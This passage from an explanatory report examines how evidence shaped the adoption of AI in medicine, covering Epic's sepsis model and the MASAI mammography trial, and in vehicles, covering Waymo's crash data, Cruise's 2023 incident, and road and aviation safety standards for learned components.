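Doctors were already treating many of these patients, so the alerts were even less useful than the 67% miss rate suggests. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the missed patients still received antibiotics in time. The other 680 or so had neither an alert nor prompt antibiotics. The model flagged another 183 patients whose antibiotics were late. It therefore identified about 21% of the roughly 870 patients whom doctors were slow to treat, compared with 39% of those who received prompt treatment. If doctors were acting on the alerts at the time, some of the prompt treatment may have been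 due to the model. If they weren't, the model was better at identifying patients whom doctors treated promptly anyway than those whose treatment was late.

Singh gave two reasons for the gap between the results. Epic had used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model could score well by using signs that a clinician was already concerned about the patient.

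A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital tested this suspicion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) reports that the model's accuracy, again measured by AUC, was 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, it fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, little better than chance, when they counted only those made before anyone had suspected an infection and ordered a blood culture.

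Epic's model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and is among the easiest kinds of model to understand. An outsider with full access could have seen that it used antibiotics as a predictor and asked why. But Epic kept the model proprietary, so the failure was due more to secrecy than to the model being hard to interpret.

Epic disputed the 2021 Michigan study, saying the researchers had set the alert threshold low, which produces more false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the 67% the system missed, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. That association may reflect other improvements in care, but deaths are the outcome that matters most, and the Michigan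 study did not measure them.

The model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more complicated patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

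### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports from company documents that Epic now recommends hospitals train the model on their own data before using it with patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. The criticism may have influenced these decisions, but it can't have started the work. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), a news story in the AI Incident Database, Epic says it began developing the new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared.

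In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
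| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. But most alerts are still false, largely because sepsis is uncommon. If a share *s* of patients have sepsis, the share of flagged patients who really have it is

(sensitivity × s) / [sensitivity × s + (1 − specificity) × (1 − s)].

At Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83, about 13% of flagged patients had sepsis. Even if specificity rose to 0.95, about two out of three flagged patients would not have it.

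The scores in the second row show why a hospital can't just use another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. All four health systems had tuned the model on their own patients, so the results don't show how it performs without tuning. The study also did not examine whether the alerts save lives.

The researchers wanted to run both versions without showing anyone the scores, but couldn't because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, was able to run the new version this way before deciding whether to use it. It trained the model on about 250,000 past visits, then ran it on patients for more than five months in 2024, storing the scores where no clinician would see them. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*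 (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition.

The overall figure overstates the model's performance on patients who are hard to judge. In two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom doctors have more reason to want help, the AUC was 0.75.

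The number of sepsis cases in the test also depended on the definition used. The same visits contained 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 but only 2,366 under a definition based on federal quality reporting, so two hospitals using different definitions could correctly report very different miss rates for the same model.

Many hospitals have been slow to replace the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 organisations were still using it in May 2025, compared with 78 using the second version. Wong and colleagues report that by August, 95 organisations representing 731 hospitals had the second version and more than 100 organisations still had the first. Four years after the outside test, most of these organisations were still running the model that had failed it. Some may have tuned the alerts or found them useful locally, and replacing a model takes staff and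 money. Elsewhere, the alerts became such a nuisance that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. The FDA has since cleared a rival sepsis tool from Bayesian Health.

### Testing AI in breast screening on 100,000 women

Swedish researchers approached mammography much more cautiously. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every breast X-ray. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI. According to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*, the AI gave each X-ray a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. It also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

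Kohli (2026) reports in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that the 2023 interim results showed a 44% reduction in screen readings. Replacing two readings with one halves the work on an X-ray, so a 44% reduction means that nearly nine in ten X-rays were read by only one radiologist. Those women had no second reader to catch a missed cancer because the AI had given their X-rays a low score. A later analysis found that the AI group had 29% more cancers detected at screening.

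Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily better, because screening also finds some that would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore waited to count the *interval cancers*. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, define these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. If the AI were sending X-rays that showed cancer to a single reader who then missed it, the number of interval cancers should rise.

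HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers (those found between screenings) per 1,000 women screened with AI, compared with 1.76 for double reading without AI. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that double reading without AI found 73.8% of the cancers. Screening with AI found about 80%, a share inferred from the other figures, and the difference was statistically significant.

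Some accounts go further than the trial does. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The rates correspond to roughly 82 women with interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. With numbers that small, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio is

exp[ ln(82/93) ± 1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93) ] ≈ 0.65 to 1.19.

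The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it did. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, since the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of nearly a fifth.

Screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Ordinary screening would probably have found some of the remaining extra cancers at the next round, when treatment might have been harder. Others may have been harmless. Results from later rounds would help to separate the two.

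The results also come from a setting where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so American hospitals have no second reading to save, and the trial did not test using AI to replace the only reader. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* calls MASAI the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported so far. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double (2026)* cautiously concludes that the approach ["may be considered for implementation"].

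### Language models reached doctors without that kind of test

The uses of AI that have grown fastest in medicine mostly involve reading and writing text, which language models do well. The AMA's respondents named the uses they had brought into their practice:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
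| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Suppliers' figures can be higher than those from surveys. In *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, O'Reilly (2026) reports an estimate by OpenEvidence that 40% of US doctors use its tool daily. The tool answers medical questions from published research. In one survey, however, only 39% of respondents used AI to summarise research at all, so the company's estimate is probably too high or counts something different.

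Researchers know much less about how often these tools are wrong in ordinary use. The experiments in which they planted errors in a model's advice show how doctors respond to mistakes, but not how often the model makes them by itself. Doctors who spot an error in a draft usually correct it without reporting it, so these errors go uncounted. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong when, for example, a chart summary leaves out an allergy.

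A hospital could measure this by having staff compare a sample of summaries with the full records. But finding no serious errors in 300 summaries would not rule out a rate of about 1%, or 500 serious errors a year in a hospital that produces 50,000 summaries annually. The check would have to be larger or continue over time.

As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's own *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* may not identify such devices reliably, since the agency said there in 2025 that it hoped to mark them in a future update.

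Doctors can use language models anyway because the FDA regulates products by their intended use. Software that drafts a letter or a billing code generally isn't a medical device. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot without claiming that it diagnoses disease may not need clearance either, even if doctors use it for that. American law also doesn't treat some software that makes recommendations to doctors as a medical device, as long as it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

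A tool that links its answers to published papers lets doctors carry out that review. They may not do it between appointments, but the exclusion depends on whether the software makes the review possible, not on how often doctors open the papers.

### Did use follow the evidence?

Evidence from hospitals' own experience had the clearest effect on use. False alarms led some hospitals to turn off their sepsis alerts, and Mass General Brigham made its silent test a condition of considering the new model. The effect of the published Michigan study is less certain. Epic changed the features that the researchers had criticised, but it had already begun the work, and many hospitals kept the old version for years.

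The final results of the MASAI trial appeared only in January 2026, so it is too early to say how far it will change screening. The trial measured what happened to patients after radiologists began to rely on the system. Health services lacked this kind of evidence when Epic's model spread.

In the AMA survey, 88% of doctors wanted validation by a trusted entity, yet their use of AI to summarise research had tripled in two years without evidence comparable to MASAI. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a doctor may reasonably ask for less evidence about a tool that finds papers, which the doctor can read, than about one that decides whether a second radiologist looks at an X-ray. That reasoning is weaker for chart summaries, which save time only if the doctor doesn't read the whole chart.

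Surveys about AI in general can't show whether doctors' trust follows the evidence. A doctor who has read the MASAI results and uses the first version of Epic's model has good reason to trust the AI tested in MASAI and doubt Epic's model, but can give only one answer. Researchers could instead ask doctors whether they would act on a named tool's output without checking it, and compare the answers with how well that tool performs.

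## How has doubt shaped the use of AI in cars and aircraft?

An American carmaker can put a new model on the road without federal approval. The company declares that the car meets the safety standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate later and seek a recall. Some states also require permits for driverless cars. An aircraft maker has to satisfy the authorities before a new design can carry paying passengers. Engineers in the two industries had much the same doubts about learned components, but robotaxi companies could gather evidence by driving on public roads, while aircraft makers first needed an agreed way to show that a learned component is acceptable.

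### How Waymo expanded

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a research project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, the American insurers' research institute. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities by September 2026.

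Expanding in stages limits the harm that a bad system can do before anyone notices. Suppose a new system is twice as likely as a human driver to be in a crash that injures someone. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.8 such crashes per million miles. After 3 million miles, the new system would have had about 23, compared with about 11 for human drivers. That difference is too large to be explained by chance, and the company could stop. But Waymo's fleet now drives about 50 million miles every three months, so it covers 3 million miles in less than a week, probably before anyone has finished investigating the first crash.

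Waymo had no driverless record to rely on when it first removed the driver from its cars. It uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo describes its goal as an absence of unreasonable risk. Its engineers list possible hazards, set criteria for accepting each one, and check every new software version against those criteria before release. They also compare the car's ability to avoid collisions with that of a model driver who is sober and already looking at the danger, a higher standard than the average motorist.

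In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in place of those involved. The simulated car avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The 82% is more informative, because a car can avoid starting most fatal crashes by keeping to the speed limit and stopping at red lights.

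### Do Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages. The intervals are approximate and leave out any uncertainty in the human crash rate.

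| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The interval for serious injuries is wide because Waymo's cars had only three such crashes. By the usual calculation for rare events, a fleet with three crashes could have a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance. Dividing these figures by 58 gives the range in the table, and even the bottom of that range would be a very large improvement.

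Doubt about these figures comes mainly from the comparison with human drivers, rather than from chance, because Waymo's analysts have to estimate how often people would have crashed on the same streets. They start with police records and mileage for the counties where the cars operate, then give more weight to the areas where the cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

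The weighting matters most in San Francisco. Human drivers there have an estimated 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56, so its 90% reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on the high estimate for humans. But if the true human rate were half that estimate, the reduction would still be 80%.

Waymo's staff have published the method in peer-reviewed journal papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and the company lets anyone download the data. The result has also been stable. The reduction in injury crashes was already 80% at 7.1 million miles, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

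The best independent check is the IIHS study. Its researchers took the crashes that robotaxi companies had reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

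The researchers had to make many judgments about individual reports, but they would have needed to overlook more than 130 serious Waymo crashes to erase the difference. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had not driven far. The study relied on Waymo for the number of miles its cars had driven.

Critics also object to the human drivers with whom Waymo is compared. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the complaint that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. An analysis of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, partly answers this, because it shows that newer cars account for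 little of the difference. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

Other differences are harder to adjust for. Waymo's cities get almost no snow. Its analysts can't account for the time of day because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. The cars also sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But an empty car can still hit a pedestrian, and Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93.

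The improvement was smallest in front-to-rear crashes. Waymo had 88 of these that caused an injury, compared with an expected 169, and they made up almost half of its injury crashes. A car can do little to avoid a driver who runs into it from behind, so better software may not reduce these much further.

The comparison can't yet show whether Waymo's cars are less deadly. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles for a meaningful result. At the national death rate used in the earlier calculation of test miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo's record does include at least one death if crashes are counted regardless of fault. *Data* (2026), a news report on Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

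### What the crash figures leave out

A car can behave dangerously many times before it hurts anyone. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the software had instructions not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. As a result, the software could treat a car that had correctly stopped for a bus as blocking it, and drive the car on to clear the road.

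The cars had recognised the buses, so a better detector would not have helped. Two sensible aims conflicted in a situation the developers apparently had not tested well enough. Waymo changed the software in November 2025 and announced a recall in December. But most of the violations came after the company said it had finished the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the repair had worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but schools close for the summer and the police don't see every violation.

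The cars had similar trouble on freeways, which Waymo added to its service in three cities in 2025. In April and May 2026, they drove into construction zones 13 times. According to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, this could happen because the software failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. One passenger said his car sped up among the cones while police followed it.

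Waymo took its cars off freeways while it worked on the problem, but later put them back. In November, California barred them from its freeways after further incidents, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from these events.

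The table of crashes doesn't include these incidents because they caused no injuries and Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The cars have driven too few freeway miles for a comparison there. Waymo's excellent record was therefore no evidence of how safely its cars drove on freeways, which it had just added to its operational domain.

The record is also slow to show when safety gets worse. Waymo has had about one serious-injury crash per 90 million miles, or one every five or six months at its current mileage. If a new version of the software doubled that rate, the company would probably replace it before the increase was visible in the data. The total number of injury crashes would show a change much sooner, but it doesn't necessarily rise or fall with the number of serious ones.

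Thousands of cars that run the same software can also fail at the same time. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 turned off the traffic lights in a third of the city. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes how Waymo's cars treated the dark junctions as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that they could go. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer, so cars stood still and blocked traffic. Waymo's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash. Waiting for confirmation kept passengers safe, but the stopped cars could have blocked a fire engine.

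Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that company dashboards can work as publicity that plays down such unusual cases, according to Infobae. Infobae also cites federal records that list 797 Waymo crashes in six months. That total exaggerates the danger, because many of the crashes were trivial. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

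### Cruise, Tesla and the limits of one company's record

General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, also tried to prove its technology by putting it on the road. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as an impact from the side, so the car pulled over to the kerb, as it normally would after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

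Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety by not showing officials the part of the video in which the car dragged her. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company admitted that it had filed a false report with federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

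The regulator acted because a Cruise car had made a frightening mistake and because it had stopped believing the company. Cruise's average crash rate had little to do with this outcome. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but couldn't work out a rate because it had no mileage for the company. A company that proves its safety by operating supplies most of the evidence itself, so once people doubt its honesty, they trust the rest of its evidence less too.

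Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car, and in January 2026 it began to give some rides without the employee. A record from supervised rides isn't comparable to Waymo's evidence, most of which came from driverless miles. The employee may prevent crashes that the software alone would not have avoided, and nobody can count those with certainty.

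IIHS says that companies have to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often other companies' cars crash. They can compare the types of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does, without knowing mileage. But a company's cars could have an ordinary mix of crashes and still crash ten times as often as human drivers. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the federal reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Requiring every company to report its driverless miles would be an easy way to improve it.

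Driverless systems differ a great deal, and an outside tester can easily identify a very bad one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track in Michigan. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Autoware isn't a commercial taxi service, and the result doesn't describe any company's cars. A few thousand miles of testing are enough to rule out a car like this one, though testing can't prove that a car will almost never kill anyone.

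### What the road standards require

Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian. If a wire broke or a programmer made a mistake, the failure falls under ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic systems. If everything worked as designed but low sun blinded the camera, it falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any fault. If the training images contained too few people in wheelchairs, the newer ISO/PAS 8800 has the most relevant guidance.

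Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) held workshops with automotive experts in Sweden, who confirmed that the car safety standard ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the way neural networks work. *Safely Entering the Deep*, their paper, recommended a "safety cage", a separate component that monitors the network and keeps the car within safe limits, and suggested that carmakers learn from aerospace.

Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, report a spring 2019 survey of 110 people with relevant projects, in fields from cars to spacecraft. At the time, developers had little suitable guidance to follow. The standards for critical software predated the spread of learned components, and guidelines written for autonomous systems appeared only several years later.

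ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are dangerous. Engineers reduce the risk in the dangerous situations they know about, for example by adding radar for when low sun blinds the cameras. They also search for unknown dangerous situations through simulation, test drives and reports from cars in service. The standard leaves the company to justify how much remaining risk is acceptable.

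UL 4600, a 2020 American standard written mainly by Koopman, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists many things that a company's argument must address, such as what the car does after a crash, how remote staff help it and how the company will learn from incidents. An independent assessor looks for gaps in the argument. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or require a particular technology. A thorough assessor might have asked Cruise what its car would do with a person underneath it, but no standard can guarantee that somebody will think to ask such a question.

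ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers learned components in cars. According to *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), one of the main risks it addresses is that a component can produce dangerous output because of how it was specified or trained, even if the code has no bugs. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the component's requirements, data, training, testing and use on the road. It sets out what a company has to achieve but rarely how.

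This master's thesis, done with IBM in Sweden, is based on interviews with 12 researchers and industry specialists about the specification. Six people then assessed the thesis's proposals. Some individuals knew the specification, but companies mostly had no formal way of following it. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is. An industry often needs more than two years to adopt a new specification, and companies also have to buy this one.

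The interviews suggest why adoption is slow. Car software teams now release small updates continually, but safety work traditionally comes near the end, when engineers test a finished product. If a team discovers at that stage that its training data were inadequate, it has to collect new data, retrain the network and test it again, which takes far longer than correcting a line of code. Interviewees also said that standards that don't match real development make verification more burdensome and lead people to take shortcuts.

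Many of the interviewees' doubts resembled those of programmers elsewhere. They wanted AI tools to take over some of the compliance work but distrusted the current tools because they were immature, and they insisted on keeping a person in charge because a person has to answer for the result. Another theme was that black boxes in cars are inevitable and that industry and society will have to accept them. This is realistic about detectors, but it increases the need for someone in the company to be able to show why a particular black box is safe enough.

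American law doesn't require companies to follow any of these documents. Many other countries approve vehicles before sale, under rules they agree at the United Nations. Since 2021, UN Regulation 157 has let them approve cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver stays ready to take over. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on much broader rules for automated driving. Under the draft, an authority would audit the company's safety management, examine its safety case and test the car before approving it, and the company would have to report incidents after sales began.

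### Why a trained network doesn't fit aviation's software rules

Airliners have been able to land themselves in fog since the 1960s, so aviation authorities don't object to automation as such. Automatic landing systems follow a radio beam using equations that engineers wrote and can explain. Regulators approve such software through a well-established process that depends on tracing the code back to its requirements.

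Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, engineers begin with requirements for what the software must do. For critical software, they break these down into detailed requirements and write code to meet each one. They record the links between requirements and code so that a reviewer can trace them in either direction. If no requirement explains a line of code, the engineers have to justify or remove it, since it might do something that nobody intended.

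For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, engineers can write the top requirement, for example that it must locate the runway's edges to within a few metres from 5 kilometres away. They can also trace the short program that multiplies the network's weights by the pixels to requirements, because it is ordinary software. But the network's behaviour comes from millions of weights, and no requirement explains why any one of them has its value. Following DO-178C would show that the computer multiplies correctly, but not that the weights are right.

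In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) set out the problem on behalf of a group that included engineers from Airbus, Thales, Safran, Renault and the French railways. They say machine learning differs from ordinary software in two basic ways, because it relies on data and because learning involves chance.

They also divide a trained network's error into three parts. Let *f* be the ideal answer to the task, *h\** the best network of the chosen type, *ĥ* the best one that the training data could lead to, and *h′* the one that training actually produced. With R for the true error, as before, the network's shortfall is

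R(h′) − R(f) = [R(h\*) − R(f)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h\*)] + [R(h′) − R(ĥ)].

In the runway example, the first bracket is large if the network is too simple to tell a runway from a straight road. The second is large if the training pictures include too few wet runways, and the third is large if training produced a mediocre set of weights. Even when engineers follow every rule, each source adds some error that isn't in any line of code. Engineers also can't measure the brackets separately, because nobody knows *f*, *h\** or *ĥ*. They can only estimate the total from test pictures, and that estimate has all the limits of testing.

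The group studied only networks that stop learning before they enter service. This is a sensible place to begin, because engineers can at least test the same network that will fly. If networks kept learning in the air, each aircraft would gradually end up with a different one.

Researchers have trained small neural networks to replace a very large table of instructions for keeping a drone clear of other aircraft. The table gives the right answer for each situation it covers, so engineers can compare the network with it and investigate every disagreement. They have no such table for camera images, so a network that recognizes runways is much harder to check.

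### What aviation regulators are preparing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. At Level 1, a system assists a person, for example by pointing out other aircraft or suggesting a route. At Level 2, it teams up with a person and can carry out some decisions itself while the person supervises. At Level 3, it acts largely by itself, and in the most advanced form people can't override it.

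In November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act, EASA published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation and invited comments for three months. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a further proposal to apply the general requirements to particular areas, such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

EASA's approach replaces some of the missing traceability with *learning assurance*. Engineers describe the conditions in which the network will operate and write requirements for the data, such as the number of pictures of wet runways at dusk. They check that the data meet those requirements, train the network, and test it on separate data. Then they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its answers slightly. A reviewer can trace each set of pictures to a requirement, but not each weight. This is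 evidence of how carefully a team worked, but, as with older process standards, nobody knows what failure rate a careful process achieves.

A joint committee of the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on ARP6983/ED-324, an industry standard for developing and certifying aviation products that contain machine learning. The first version focuses on networks that are fully trained before flight, and it was still a draft in late 2025. The delay is understandable, because the committee has to agree on evidence that would satisfy regulators on both sides of the Atlantic, and it has almost no approved systems to learn from.

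The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which changes in use, and expects to deal with them differently. It recommends starting with low-risk uses and expanding to others as experience grows. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, since responsibility has to stay with the people who design and operate the system. The roadmap doesn't explain how a manufacturer can get a neural network approved.

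Regulators want experience before they allow critical uses, but companies can't get much of that experience without permission. Companies can start at the low levels instead. While pilots continue to look out of the window, engineers can collect years of results from a network that only points out other aircraft, then use those results to argue for giving it more to do. This resembles Waymo's expansion from city to city, except that the pilots stay on board. As with other systems that are usually right, the pilots may gradually look out of the window less.

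### Deaths from early use and deaths from delay

Caution also leads to deaths if it delays a system that is safer than people. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, points out that if the day of the San Francisco power cut was an average one, about 115 Americans died that day in crashes with human drivers, and few of those deaths would have made the news. He argues that people tolerate human error but demand perfect machines, which delays a technology that could save tens of thousands of lives a year.

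The harm from delay today is much smaller than that. At its present pace, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, while Americans drive about 3 trillion, or 15,000 times as many. If Waymo doubled its driving for a year and its safety record held, it would prevent about 40 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. That would be worthwhile, but saving tens of thousands of lives would require driverless cars to do most of the country's driving, including in snow, on country roads and on the freeways that Waymo has just left.

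A delay now might still matter more than this. If driverless cars will eventually do most of the driving, and a year's delay today means they reach that point a year later, the delay leads to a full year of deaths that they would have prevented. This is the strongest reason to move quickly, and a RAND model that Waymo cites supports a similar conclusion. But the argument holds only if early mistakes don't also cause delays. Cruise expanded fast, but its cars then disappeared from the roads, and its collapse may have made cities more reluctant to accept other companies' cars.

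The argument also applies only to systems that are safer. Waymo's figures support letting Waymo expand on the kinds of streets where it has driven well. They don't support releasing cars from a rival that publishes no mileage, and they didn't justify overlooking the construction zones. A regulator can let a company expand in some conditions and restrict it in others, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but still allowed it on city streets.

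Airline travel has much less to gain from haste. The airline association IATA counted 244 deaths on board in 2024, among about 40 million flights worldwide. About as many people die on American roads every two days. Even a perfect AI pilot could save few lives, and a bad one could kill hundreds in one crash. Unlike a car, an aircraft also can't pull over when its software can't handle a situation. Approving learned components slowly is reasonable for airliners, although it means going without some benefits, such as a second system that could warn a tired crew about the wrong runway.

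Accidents in small private aircraft kill several hundred people a year in the United States, often because a single pilot with modest training makes a mistake in bad weather. The FAA already accepts less demanding evidence for small aircraft than for airliners, because fewer people are at risk and a safety device can't help if it is too expensive to certify. A neural network that warns such a pilot about terrain or traffic could do more good than one in an airliner, and the pilot could keep flying without it if it failed.

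## How can an organisation decide while doubt remains?

An organisation with doubts about a system can refuse it, limit it to uses where the evidence is strong, try it on a small scale, or release it everywhere. Any of these choices, including refusal, can lead to deaths.

### One decision over ten years

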